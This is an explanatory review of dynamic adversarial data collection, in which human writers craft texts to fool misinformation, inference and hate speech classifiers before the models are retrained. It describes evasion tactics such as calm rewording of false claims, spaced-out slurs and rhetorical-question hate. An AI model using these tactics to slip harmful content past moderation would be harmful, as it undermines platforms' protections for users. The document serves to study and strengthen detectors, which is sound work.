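# Dynamic adversarial data collection for misinformation and harm detection: using human writers to find a classifier's failures

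## What detection models learn, and how superficial cues mislead them

Dynamic adversarial data collection is a method for building the training and test data of text classifiers. People write texts meant to fool a working classifier, other people check that each text has the right label, and developers retrain the classifier on the results before the next round. Researchers have run the full cycle with hate speech detectors. Experiments on misinformation have covered parts of the cycle, but no published study seems to have taken a misinformation classifier through several rounds of human writing and retraining. The method is meant to address a weakness in the usual way of building and testing classifiers, under which a model can score very well while learning little about truth or harm.

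### How detectors work

A detection model, or detector, is a classifier that assigns a text a label such as false, hateful or acceptable. Developers collect texts, have people label them, and set some aside, often a fifth. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make its outputs match the labels on the remaining texts. Developers then test the model on the held-out texts and report its accuracy or its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. This procedure doesn't specify how the model should arrive at a label, so the model can use any feature that separates the labels in the training texts.

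A content-only detector judges a text from its wording alone, while an evidence-based detector retrieves documents and compares the claim with them. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced a large fact-checking dataset of the same name and a simple evidence-based detector. The detector finds the Wikipedia pages whose vocabulary is most similar to the claim's, picks out the sentences closest to the claim, and passes them with the claim to a classifier, which labels the claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information".

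Today's language models can do either job. A model asked whether a pasted article is fake is a content-only detector, and the same model with a search tool is an evidence-based one. How much the evidence helps depends on its quality. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale. Standard models without outside sources reached F1 scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.3, and web search helped moderately. A database of summarised PolitiFact articles raised the best model's score to 0.90, but the summaries included PolitiFact's verdict, so a model that retrieved the right entry was also given the answer. Those models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones do very well when given the relevant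 evidence. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SciTrue*, gave Claude Fable 5 scientific claims with either the original table or figure or a tampered copy, and it judged both versions correctly for 98.15% of the pairs.

### What makes a cue superficial

A superficial cue is a feature of the text that predicts the label in the training data but does not make the text false or harmful. Researchers can check whether a feature predicts the label by counting how often it appears with each label. To test whether it makes the text false or harmful, they can change the feature, keep the claim the same, and see whether the correct label changes.

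In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited a popular corpus of real and fake news and found the name Reuters in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. The name is a superficial cue because deleting it does not change whether the article's assertions are true. A conflict between the date in a claim and the date in a reliable record is a legitimate signal, because correcting the date can turn a false claim into a true one.

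It is harder to say whether alarmist tone is a superficial cue, because it does tend to accompany falsehood. *Credibility-based Fake News Detection* (2019) reports more negative sentences in fake news and slightly more neutral ones in true news, and *An Emotional Analysis of False Information in Social Media and News Articles* (2019) found significant differences between real and false news for most of the emotions it examined. The pattern may therefore hold in the texts a detector classifies in use, and not only in a badly gathered dataset. If so, alarmist tone might not be an artifact under the rival definition in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021), which counts a feature as an artifact only if it correlates with the label in the training data but would not do so in an ideal sample of the task.

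It fails the test above, however. A false claim rewritten calmly is still false, and an accurate flood warning is alarming for good reason. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, make the same argument about sentiment in general: emotion in a text does not determine whether the text is true. The stricter definition has a price, because it classes as superficial some features that would raise average accuracy. A platform deciding which posts its fact-checkers should read first might sensibly use tone. The trouble starts when tone settles the verdict, since the author of a false claim can change the tone at almost no cost. (Hate speech differs here: contempt in the wording can be part of the harm.)

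### A worked example: negation in FEVER

FEVER contains 185,445 short claims. Writers turned Wikipedia sentences into claims, then produced altered versions by paraphrasing, negating, swapping one entity for another, or making the claim broader or narrower. In a separate step, annotators labelled each claim against Wikipedia. Thorne and colleagues report that during trials, most writers struggled to negate a claim except by adding "not". The team changed the interface to highlight and discourage such claims, but the pattern was still present in the finished data.

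Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* that 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training set were in refuted claims, as were 88% of those of "failed to" and 90% of those of "yet to", even though refuted claims made up only about a fifth of the set.

To rank phrases by how much they give away, Schuster and colleagues used local mutual information (LMI):

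$$\mathrm{LMI}(w,l) = p(w,l)\cdot\log\frac{p(l\mid w)}{p(l)}$$

Here w is a phrase and l a label. The fraction compares the label's probability when the phrase is present, p(l|w), with its overall probability, p(l). The factor in front, p(w,l), is the share of all phrase occurrences in the dataset that are occurrences of w in claims labelled l. It keeps rare phrases from dominating the list. Suppose a toy dataset has 1,000 phrase occurrences, 200 of them in refuted claims, so p(l) for the refuted label is 0.2. The values for three invented phrases, using natural logarithms, are as follows.

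| Phrase | Occurrences | In refuted claims | p(w,l) | p(l given w) | LMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "did not" | 50 | 40 | 0.040 | 0.80 | 0.040 × ln 4 = 0.0555 |
| "never once" | 2 | 2 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 0.002 × ln 5 = 0.0032 |
| "was born" | 50 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.20 | 0.010 × ln 1 = 0 |

"Never once" predicts the label perfectly but scores far below "did not", because a model that learned it would get only two more answers right. "Was born" occurs in refuted claims exactly as often as expected by chance, so it scores zero.

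Cues like these can make a classifier much more accurate. Schuster and colleagues trained BERT, a standard language model of the time, on the claims with all the evidence removed. It labelled 61.7% correctly, where guessing gives 33.3%. World knowledge could explain some of that, so they also trained an older type of model twice, once with word representations learned from a large body of text and once with random ones. The scores were 57.3% and 54.1%, which suggests that knowledge contributed little, at least in that model. The way people wrote the claims seems to matter more. *AmbiFC* (2021) reports 62.2% accuracy without evidence on the dataset of the same name, whose claims derive from questions people really asked, against 60.5% for always giving the most common label.

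Schuster and colleagues then built a test set in which the wording of a claim does not help predict its label. One FEVER claim reads "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers", and the evidence that he played for them for 13 seasons refutes it. The researchers wrote a second refuted pair, matching the claim that he played for the Lakers with evidence that he played for the Giants and no other team. Swapping the evidence between the two claims produces two supported pairs. Each claim, including the one with "did not", now appears once as supported and once as refuted, so a detector that ignores the evidence can only guess. The researchers started with 239 pairs and ended with 956.

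The accuracy of NSMN, then the leading FEVER system, dropped from 81.8% on the ordinary development set to 58.7% on the balanced one, where chance is 50%. BERT, given both claim and evidence, dropped from 86.2% to 58.3%. The selection of difficult claims does not explain the loss, because the originals all came from cases that NSMN had labelled correctly. Bad labels do not explain it either, since two people who labelled a sample agreed with the dataset 94% of the time.

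Half the pairs, however, contain invented evidence that contradicts the real Wikipedia, so a model that had memorised the facts would do badly on them too, whatever it had learned about negation. Memorisation is certainly a concern in newer systems. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on FEVER and got 96.18% accuracy. When they deleted the sentences the model had cited and tested it again, it kept about 89% of that accuracy, even after four rounds of deletion. They attribute this to memorised knowledge, but wording cues could produce much the same pattern. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports 79.09% accuracy on FEVER's supported and refuted claims for a model that saw only the claims. The fine-tuned Llama model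 had also never seen a training example with its evidence missing, so nothing had taught it to abstain. Whichever explanation is right, a detector can make little use of the evidence in its input.

The cue was hard to remove even once it was known. Schuster and colleagues gave extra weight in training to claims that contained a giveaway phrase but had a different label from the one it usually signals. BERT's score on the balanced set rose by 3.3 points, to 61.6%, and its score on the ordinary set fell by 1.6 points. The best of the later training methods that *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) compares reached 66.25%.

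### Emotional tone as a current case

In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) tested how tone affects detectors that judge an article by its content alone. They had a language model rewrite news articles in a positive, negative or neutral tone and told it not to change any facts. In their first experiment, they made the real articles negative and the fake ones positive. The F1 of RoBERTa, a fine-tuned model in the BERT family, fell from 81.33 to 59.82 (out of 100) on 90 political articles and from 74.05 to 57.96 on 1,584 celebrity stories. The F1 of SheepDog, a detector trained to withstand changes of publishing style, fell by 11.48 and 6.44 points respectively. Llama-3.1-8B, used without any task-specific training, started with lower scores and dropped 4 to 5 points.

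They then rewrote every article in each tone. These are the Llama model's results on the 792 fake and 792 real celebrity stories.

| Version of the articles | Fake articles called fake | Real articles called fake |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 267 (33.7%) | 159 (20.1%) |
| Neutral | 201 (25.4%) | 162 (20.5%) |
| Positive | 438 (55.3%) | 401 (50.6%) |
| Negative | 505 (63.8%) | 431 (54.4%) |

The detector tended to label neutral articles real and emotional ones fake, whether the emotion was positive or negative. Its answers depended far more on tone than on whether the article was true. The share it labeled fake was higher for negative articles than for neutral ones, by 34 percentage points among real articles and 38 among fake ones. Between real and fake articles of the same tone, the difference was always less than 10 points.

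An expert checked ten articles in each tone and found altered facts, mostly in quotations, in three of the negative rewrites and none of the neutral ones, so the neutral results are the safest to rely on. Tahmasebi and colleagues also propose a remedy, AdSent, which neutralises the tone of every article before training and again before classification. On the neutralised political articles, AdSent scored 87.76, compared with 82.98 for SheepDog.

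The language models in that study were small, and not all larger ones share the fault. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave four frontier models genuine articles without any evidence. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 wrongly called entertainment news fake more often than hard news, by 10.1 and 8.8 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap. Rewriting the entertainment stories in a hard-news style changed little, so tone does not seem to explain most of the bias in the models that have it.

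### Why a test set from the same source cannot reveal the cue

Verma separates two error rates that published scores tend to merge, the rate on texts drawn the same way as the training data and the rate on texts encountered in use. A held-out test measures the first. The two rates agree only when the two kinds of text are alike, and superficial cues are one way they may differ. In FEVER's development set, 90% of the occurrences of "did not" also fell in refuted claims, so a model that had learned the phrase scored higher for it. Thorne and colleagues took care that no Wikipedia page supplied claims to more than one part of the dataset. This keeps facts from leaking between parts, but the writers' habits were the same in each.

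The corpus that Verma audited is an extreme case. A classifier given only each article's topic field scored a perfect F1 of 1.000. After Verma removed the topic field, the agency name and the duplicate articles, a simple word-based classifier still scored 0.9814, and deleting the thousand most predictive words lowered that only to 0.926. The remaining cue was house style, spread across too many small features to list. On a separate collection of short political claims, the same kind of classifier ranked true and false claims barely better than chance. The near-perfect scores did not indicate this drop, though some of it must come from moving between full articles and single sentences.

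Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, found a simpler cue, article length, in an Urdu news corpus where fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. A detector trained on that corpus scored an F1 of 0.929 on held-out articles. On a second corpus, where half the articles were real and both classes had similar lengths, it labeled 99.7% of the articles fake.

Detectors that check claims against evidence can also learn superficial cues. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained one on data in which a fixed placeholder replaced the evidence whenever the right answer was "not enough information". Its F1 for that answer was perfect on test data built the same way, and zero when the evidence was on topic but inconclusive. A pattern in the test can inflate the scores of frontier models too. Bao and colleagues noticed that most claims in their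 benchmark appeared twice, once with supporting evidence and once with tampered evidence. Pairing the identical claims and marking the higher-scoring copy as supported raised the share of correctly judged pairs from 72.2% to 93.5%. The task's rules allowed this, but claims in ordinary use do not come in such pairs.

Other ways of looking for cues have limits. Testing on a second dataset exposes only the cues that the two datasets do not share. Writing a balanced test set, as Schuster and colleagues did, requires someone to suspect the cue beforehand. Wan and colleagues chose sentiment, training a detector on rumours in which tone mostly predicted whether the claim was true and testing it on rumours in which that relationship was reversed. Its accuracy was 31.0%, against 89.7% for a detector trained on a random sample of the same size. A person trying to fool a live detector does not need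 to suspect a particular cue. If a false claim gets through once its author has reworded it calmly, developers can use that recorded failure for testing and retraining before anyone has worked out which cue was responsible.

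## How one round of collection works, from writing to retraining

Retraining takes thousands of recorded failures, and developers need to trust the label on each one. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) describe in detail how they collected theirs. Their task was natural language inference (NLI), in which a model classifies a statement as true, false or undetermined based on a passage. An evidence-based detector does much the same task once it has found its evidence, and Nie and colleagues included a version of FEVER in their training data.

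### The steps of a round

Developers first choose the target model, usually the best they can train, because writers working against a weak one would spend their time on errors that better models no longer make. Relying on a single model is also risky, because writers may find quirks peculiar to it. From the second round on, Nie and colleagues trained several copies of their model from different random seeds and picked one at random to answer each attempt.

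Each writer then receives a passage and a label, and must write a statement that fits the label but that the model will misclassify. Assigning the label in advance stops writers from all producing the easiest kind of error. The instructions describe the labels in everyday terms such as "definitely correct", because when a writer misunderstands a label, a correct prediction by the model can look like an error. For harmful content, the instructions must also define harm. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, ran three rounds against a detector of offensive messages. They asked writers for messages that would be out of place in "a friendly conversation with someone you just met online".

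The model classifies each text as soon as the writer submits it. In Nie and colleagues' study, the writer also saw the probability of every label. If a small change of wording makes the wrong label more likely, the writer can then try more changes of that kind. When the model answered correctly, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds.

Nie and colleagues paid a bonus for a statement only if it fooled the model and other people confirmed its label. Without the second condition, writers could earn the bonus by submitting mislabelled texts, which are the easiest way to make a model look wrong. Dinan and colleagues instead rewarded writers with points that had no cash value.

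Validators then check the texts that fooled the model, so that a writer's mistake does not count as the model's. Label errors are concentrated among these texts. In Nie and colleagues' study, two validators looked at each one, and a third broke ties. The researchers kept a text if the validators sided with the writer and discarded it if the disagreement persisted. Validators could also overrule the writer's label.

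Next, the developers split the data. Nie and colleagues put only verified fooling examples into the development and test sets, while the training set also included the statements that the model had labelled correctly. They reserved some writers for the test set alone because in FEVER the same writing habits ran through every part of the dataset. Their results suggest that this precaution was worthwhile. RoBERTa, trained on standard NLI data and FEVER, scored 32.8% on the whole test set and 33.7% on the reserved writers' share of it. Adding the three rounds of adversarial data to its training raised these scores to 53.7% and 49.7%. Nie and colleagues call the four-point difference negligible, but it appeared only after the model had trained on the other writers' work, so part of the improvement probably came from learning those writers' habits.

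Finally, the developers train a new model on both the new texts and the earlier data, so that it still handles the cases the previous model got right, and the writers then try to fool the new model. Without this step, the writers could keep collecting examples of a failure they had already found.

Here, "deployed" means only that the model runs on a server and responds to the writers live. No published study seems to have used a platform's production moderation system as the target. Three of the four researchers on Dinan's team worked at Facebook, but their detector was a research model they had trained on public comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. An earlier project may have had a commercial connection. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost challenged workers to find errors that a model's owners did not know about. Ipeirotis thanked AdSafe Media, an advertising-safety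 company, in *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk* (2011), but that does not show that anyone attacked a system in commercial use.

### The verified fooling rate

A fooling example is a text that the target model labels wrongly and that human checkers label correctly. The verified fooling rate is the share of submitted texts that meet both conditions:

$$\text{verified fooling rate}=\frac{\text{texts that fool the model and whose label validators uphold}}{\text{all texts submitted}}$$

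Suppose writers submit 200 texts and the model's label differs from the writer's on 80 of them. The raw fooling rate is 80/200, or 40%. If validators uphold the writer's label on 60 of those 80, the verified fooling rate is 60/200, or 30%, because the 20 rejected texts still count as submissions.

If nobody checks the other 120 texts, a mistake that the writer and the model share goes unnoticed. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) describes software that lets the people running a collection send such texts to validators as well.

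The rate also depends on the collection rules. In Adversarial NLI, every attempt counts as a submitted text, so the raw rate is roughly one divided by the average number of tries. Writers in the first round needed 3.4 tries on average, which would give 29%, close to the reported raw rate of 29.68%. More patient writers could fool the model on more passages and still record a lower rate. The rate does not estimate how often the model errs on ordinary content, because it is calculated from texts that people wrote to cause errors.

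### Practices that look similar

Some projects have people write examples to fool a live model but never replace the model. DADC Workshop's *The DADC Shared Task* (2022) describes one such competition, in which each team wrote 100 questions. Using a fixed model can produce a hard test set, but it cannot show whether retraining would remove a weakness or only lead the writers to another one.

In filtering, developers run a model over an existing dataset and keep the items it gets wrong. The texts are natural and nobody has to write new ones, but the method can only find weaknesses that those texts expose.

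In unstructured red teaming, people probe a system however they like and report what goes wrong. They may find failures that no labelling scheme covered. But if they don't record their unsuccessful attempts, the total number of attempts is unknown and the fooling rate can't be calculated. Unstructured red teaming also doesn't require a second person to check the label or the developers to retrain the model.

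### From a security contest to Adversarial NLI

The method takes the names of its roles from computer security, where the Build It Break It Fix It contest had some teams write programs and others attack them. Ettinger, Rao and colleagues adapted the contest to language in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (2017). Builder teams trained systems, mainly to judge whether a film review was positive. Breaker teams saw the systems' output on one set of sentences, then made slight changes to other sentences. "I love this movie!" might become "I'm mad for this movie!", which a crude system could mistake for anger. The original and altered sentences broke a system if it got one right and the other wrong, which tied the failure to a specific change. But the breakers had no live feedback, and the contest ended after scoring, so no builder retrained a system for a second attack.

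In 2019, Dinan and colleagues ran three rounds of adversarial collection. In each round, workers wrote 1,000 offensive messages that the detector labelled safe, and the team then retrained it. The team also collected offensive messages the standard way, with no model to fool. Profanity appeared in 18.2% of the standard messages, but in 2.6%, 1.5% and 1.2% of those from the three adversarial rounds, where writers used more negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world. The detector had evidently relied on swear words, and the writers discovered this without being told.

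On a test set of adversarial messages, the detector retrained on three rounds of adversarial data reached an F1 of 67.6, compared with 41.8 for one trained on the same amount of standard data. Some of that lead is unsurprising, because the adversarial training and test messages came from the same procedure. On the standard test set, the adversarially trained detector scored 83.7, below the other detector's 88.0.

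Two features of the design limit what the scores can show. Workers wrote only offensive messages, and the safe ones came from an existing collection of small talk, so a detector could have learned to tell the two sources apart, much as the classifiers in Verma's audit did with news outlets. Also, from the second round on, a message counted only if it fooled both the original detector and the newest one. This excluded messages that the original caught but the newest missed, which would have shown where retraining made the detector worse. Retraining did make it worse on the original Wikipedia comments, lowering F1 from 83.3 to 78.0 over the three rounds.

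Adversarial NLI was a much larger undertaking, with 169,265 texts.

| Round | Target model | Texts | Raw fooling rate | Verified fooling rate | Mean tries | Mean time per verified example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18,946 | 29.68% | 18.33% | 3.4 | 199 seconds |
| 2 | RoBERTa, several copies | 47,460 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 6.4 | 355 seconds |
| 3 | RoBERTa, several copies | 102,859 | 17.47% | 8.60% | 6.4 | 284 seconds |

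In rounds 2 and 3, checking ruled out about half of the apparent failures, so the raw rate was about twice the verified rate. The verified rate rose slightly in round 3 because that round added news, fiction, speech transcripts and how-to guides, while the first two had used only Wikipedia passages. On Wikipedia passages alone, the verified rate fell again, to 6.92%.

Retraining may not explain all of the drop after round 1, because Nie and colleagues also switched to a stronger type of model and doubled the number of tries. A cleaner comparison uses test-set scores from a single type of model. RoBERTa scored 54.0% on the round 1 test set before training on any adversarial data, and 68.7% after training on the round 1 texts. Its score on the round 2 test set rose from 19.3% to 44.3% after the round 2 texts were added to the training data. Accuracy on the standard NLI datasets barely changed.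 Training on the collected texts therefore fixed some of the weaknesses they had exposed, though 44.3% is still poor on a three-way choice.

The retrained model may still have relied on superficial cues. Nie and colleagues repeated a check that Schuster and colleagues had made on FEVER, training a model on the statements with the passages removed. Trained on the standard datasets, it scored between 29% and 33% on the three adversarial test sets, no better than guessing. This is roughly as expected, because those sets contain only texts that a target model got wrong, so a cue that the target relied on would tend to point to the wrong answer. When the training data included the adversarial texts, the same kind of model scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3. The full model, which could read the passages, scored only slightly higher, at 48.9% and 44.4%.

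Nie and colleagues attribute the small gap to the difficulty of the test sets. They point out that RoBERTa trained only on the adversarial texts scored about 86% on MNLI, a standard dataset, so the model must have learned something general from them. That seems right, but it doesn't contradict the other finding, that the old cues stopped working and the new writers introduced others that the retrained model could learn.

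### Dynabench

Facebook's AI researchers turned the procedure into a public platform, Dynabench, in September 2020. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports on the platform's first four tasks.

| Task | What the model decides | Rounds | Examples | Verified fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | Whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% |
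| Question answering | Which words in a passage answer a question | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% |
| Sentiment analysis | Whether a text is positive, negative or neutral | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% |
| Hate speech detection | Whether a text expresses hate against a protected group | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% |

Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing the tasks, because the interfaces and target models differed. The 33.24% for NLI needs even more care, because it must come from something other than a count of all four rounds, perhaps from the fourth round alone. The four rounds contain only about a thousand more examples than the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, whose verified rate was 9.52%. Even if every additional example had been verified as fooling the model, the combined rate would be about 10%.

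The original argument for Dynabench was that models master fixed tests too quickly. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) notes that models took about 18 years to match people on MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits, but only about one year to beat them on GLUE, a set of language tasks. A test can stay hard if people keep writing new examples to fool the current best model. Kiela and colleagues add that worst-case performance matters more than average accuracy for a system that people will try to defeat, which describes a content filter. They also expect collection to gradually reduce models' reliance on superficial cues. If a model answers "2" to every question that begins "how many", writers will notice and exploit the error until retraining corrects it.

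They even say that annotators will fix any model bias "in the limit". The statement-only scores from Adversarial NLI give reason to doubt this. Writers can expose a cue that the current model uses, but their own habits go into the next training set. More rounds might remove these habits too, but three rounds did not.

Kiela and colleagues concede several other difficulties. Text written to fool a model may differ from text people write for other reasons, so they recommend mixing it with ordinary data in training. Writers may fixate on the latest weakness while the model gets worse at handling earlier ones, so they propose testing every new model on all previous rounds. The method is also expensive. An Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for examples in the two standard NLI datasets. They respond that a model learns more from each adversarial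 example. In Adversarial NLI, replacing some of the standard training data with an equal amount of adversarial data improved the results, and other researchers have since tested the idea in a randomized study and in one with 20 rounds.

Facebook AI (2021) opened the platform to outside researchers a year after the launch, through a tool called Dynatask. Someone who wants to run a task submits a short proposal. Once it is approved, they write a configuration file that specifies what the writers enter and what the model returns. The software then builds the pages for writing and validation. By 2022, Thrush and colleagues counted 24 tasks, 38 rounds of collection and 559,229 examples. The eight tasks they list include hate speech detection, translation and image labelling, but none covers misinformation. Some of the 24 were private, so there may have been a misinformation task among them. The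 software could have supported one, since a content-only detector needs only a text box and a set of labels.

MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, later took over Dynabench. Its page for the group in charge, *Data-centric ML*, mentions a plan to add three tasks a year and suggests safety as a major one. The page doesn't list the current tasks, so it is unclear which tasks Dynabench hosts in 2026. There is no public sign that it has ever run a misinformation task.

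### What the writing costs

The fullest accounts from the writers' side come from the first workshop on dynamic adversarial data collection (DADC), in July 2022. Its competition asked teams to write questions about short passages that a question-answering model would get wrong. *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan, 2022) describes one team's work, using records the team kept. All three members had postgraduate training in linguistics and language technology. They spent almost 30 hours between them on their 100 questions, and the platform marked 45 as having fooled the model.

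A person working alone needed about 26 minutes for each success. Pairs needed 46 minutes of combined working time and groups of three needed 74, so each success took roughly 25 minutes of clock time regardless of group size. The three writers also rated how confident they were that each question would fool the model. Their ratings agreed only weakly to moderately, which they suspect is why the group sessions involved so much debate. Practice seemed to help, as the solo success rate rose from zero in the first session to 61% in the fourth.

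Romero Diaz and colleagues fooled the model more often on some subjects than on others. All four of their science questions succeeded, as did five of seven on literature, but only eight of 23 on sport. These numbers are small, and the team did not choose the passages or subjects. They think familiarity with a subject helped, and recommend recruiting experts for technical material. For misinformation, that would probably mean writers who know some medicine or law.

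Romero Diaz and colleagues also found that the platform sometimes scored answers incorrectly. It counted the words shared by the model's answer and the writer's, and accepted enough overlap as a match. When the right answer was a sequel to the film *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*, the model got credit for naming the film itself. They found ten such cases among their 100 questions. A detector that returns a label avoids this fault because labels can be checked for an exact match.

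The winning team prepared more systematically. Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *longhorns at DADC 2022*, listed linguistic attacks, tested them on the model and kept the ones that worked best. They report a model error rate of 62% before the organisers' validation, and 5 to 10 minutes of work per passage. Some of their trial questions were nonsense. For example, they gave the model a passage about the Texas colonist Stephen Austin and asked who had won a Golden Globe, and it answered Austin. The model picked a prominent name whenever a question began with "who", so the team wrote questions whose answer was a less prominent person in the passage.

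Examples that fool the model can be unrealistic. Romero Diaz and colleagues found the model so good at ordinary questions that they often resorted to contorted ones, such as one beginning "Despite knowledge of which fact does Buffy still allow herself to pass". They doubted that such questions would come up in practice. Dynabench's sentiment team had already found a partial remedy, which was to give some writers a real sentence from a product or service review to edit. The results were more varied than the sentences other writers made up from scratch.

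## Four rounds against a hate speech detector

The most complete record of this method applied to a harm detector is the hate speech work on Dynabench. For *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2021) ran four rounds with 20 trained writers between September 2020 and January 2021 and collected 41,255 texts. They defined hate as abuse that targets a group characteristic such as religion, ethnic origin or gender. They counted an insult to one person as acceptable unless it attacked the person's group.

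### How the task changed

The first target was a RoBERTa model trained on 11 existing English datasets of hateful and toxic text, with 468,928 entries in all. In round 1 the writers could submit anything, hateful or acceptable. Another writer checked each text, and experts in online hate settled disputes. The team retrained RoBERTa after each round. Because the old datasets were much larger, the team sometimes repeated the new texts in the training data, in one case 100 times, to give them more weight.

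In round 2, the team gave the writers 22 prompts based on earlier research into what detectors misclassify. Some were for hateful texts in forms that are hard to detect, such as a rhetorical question or a slur with spaces between the letters. Others were for acceptable texts that look hateful, such as a reply that quotes an insult to reject it.

The writers also began to produce contrast pairs by changing a text just enough to reverse its correct label. For example, a hateful statement that Muslims threaten the UK becomes acceptable when changed to "Muslims are not a threat to the UK". A detector that flags every mention of Muslims gets the second version wrong. Replacing a group with "the local council" instead removes the group but keeps the hostile wording. Altered texts made up half the data from round 2 onward, and the writers produced them without seeing how the model classified them.

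When the team checked the round 2 texts, it found that several writers were using templates, resubmitting one sentence with different group names, partly to cover every group and partly to raise their success rates. From a long series of such texts, the detector learns a simple rule that makes the rest of the series easy to classify, so the team banned templates. Some writers had also tried so hard to satisfy their prompts that they produced texts nobody would post.

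To make the texts more realistic, from round 3 onward the team had writers find real hateful content online and adapt it, making at least one substantial change each time. In round 4 each writer focused on one group, read forums hostile to it, and looked for neutral discussions that a detector might misjudge. Implied or mocking abuse rose from 15% of the hateful texts in round 2 to 29% in round 4, and validators agreed with each other less often.

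### Did the detector improve?

The model error rate is close to the verified fooling rate, except that the total seems to leave out texts the checkers rejected.

| Round | Texts | Hateful | Writers' task | Model error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,157 | 65% | Free writing | 54.7% |
| 2 | 9,996 | 50% | Prompts and contrast pairs | 34.3% |
| 3 | 9,950 | 50% | Adapted real content and contrast pairs | 27.8% |
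| 4 | 10,152 | 50% | The same, with one assigned group per writer | 27.7% |

The rate halved, though almost none of the fall came after round 3. Vidgen and colleagues think it understates the improvement, because the writers were getting better at their job too. There is also a reason to think it overstates it. The average they report for all four rounds, 36.6%, matches the figures above only if the altered texts count. If so, half the texts from round 2 onward were ones that nobody had tuned against the model, which could lower the rate without any improvement in the detector. (Kiela and colleagues give 43.90% for the same 41,255 texts. Neither paper explains the difference.)

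Scores on fixed test sets avoid this problem. The figures below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, out of 100.

| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older datasets only | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Plus round 1 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Plus rounds 1 to 3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

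Training on the round 1 texts doubled the detector's score on the round 1 test but did not help on the more realistic texts of rounds 3 and 4. The original detector beat the retrained one by three points on the round 3 test and by a negligible 0.04 on the round 4 test.

The large gain came with the round 2 texts. A detector trained on those alone, about 8,000 texts, scored 77.4 on the round 3 test and 74.9 on the round 4 test, about as good as the last row of the table. One trained on the round 1 texts alone scored 47.7 and 52.4. Adding more data after round 2 helped little. When the team combined all the datasets without repeating any, adding the round 4 texts lowered the score on the round 4 test from 73.9 to 72.9.

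Scores also depended on who had written the test. After round 2, the detector did well on a test set whose writers had all contributed to the training data. When the team held out some writers from training, performance "dropped substantially", though they give no figure. As in Adversarial NLI, the detector was partly learning its writers' habits. The team therefore drew about half of each test set from writers who did not appear in the training data, and the scores in the table reflect this.

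### HateCheck and its overlap with the prompts

The most impressive result came from an outside test, *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020). It contains 3,728 short cases in 29 tests, each isolating one kind of expression. Eighteen tests contain hateful statements, and 11 contain acceptable ones that resemble them. The team chose the tests by reviewing research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Five people labelled each case, and the team removed any on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label.

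The tests can show a weakness that an overall score doesn't reveal. In December 2020, Perspective, Google's moderation tool, classified 76.6% of the cases correctly, but only 3.8% of the acceptable statements that negate a hateful one, such as "No Muslim deserves to die".

Vidgen and colleagues' first target model scored 60% on HateCheck and their fourth scored 95%, with similar accuracy on hateful and acceptable cases. But HateCheck was not a fully independent test. Vidgen and Waseem worked on both projects, and the round 2 prompts describe many of the weaknesses that HateCheck tests. About seven of HateCheck's 11 tests of acceptable content have a close counterpart among the prompts, including harmless swearing, insults to objects and quoted hate. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge the risk, and found only 21 texts in their dataset that matched HateCheck cases when capitals and punctuation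 were ignored. But training on similar sentences can still raise a detector's score, even if the exact test sentences are not in the training data.

The overlap can't explain the whole improvement, because much of the gain came before the prompts existed. The detector trained on the older datasets and round 1 already got 91% of the hateful cases and 67% of the acceptable ones right, or about 84% overall. Most of the later gain was on acceptable cases, where accuracy rose from 67% to 93%, and these are the cases where the prompts and HateCheck are most alike. Röttger and colleagues caution more generally that a good score shows only that a model lacks the weaknesses tested.

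### What deserves the credit

It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from having a model to fool. Round 2 introduced the prompts, the contrast pairs and an even balance of labels together, and the writers were trained specialists throughout. No comparison group wrote the same kinds of text without a target model. The tests for rounds 2 to 4 also contain contrast pairs, which favours any detector trained on such pairs.

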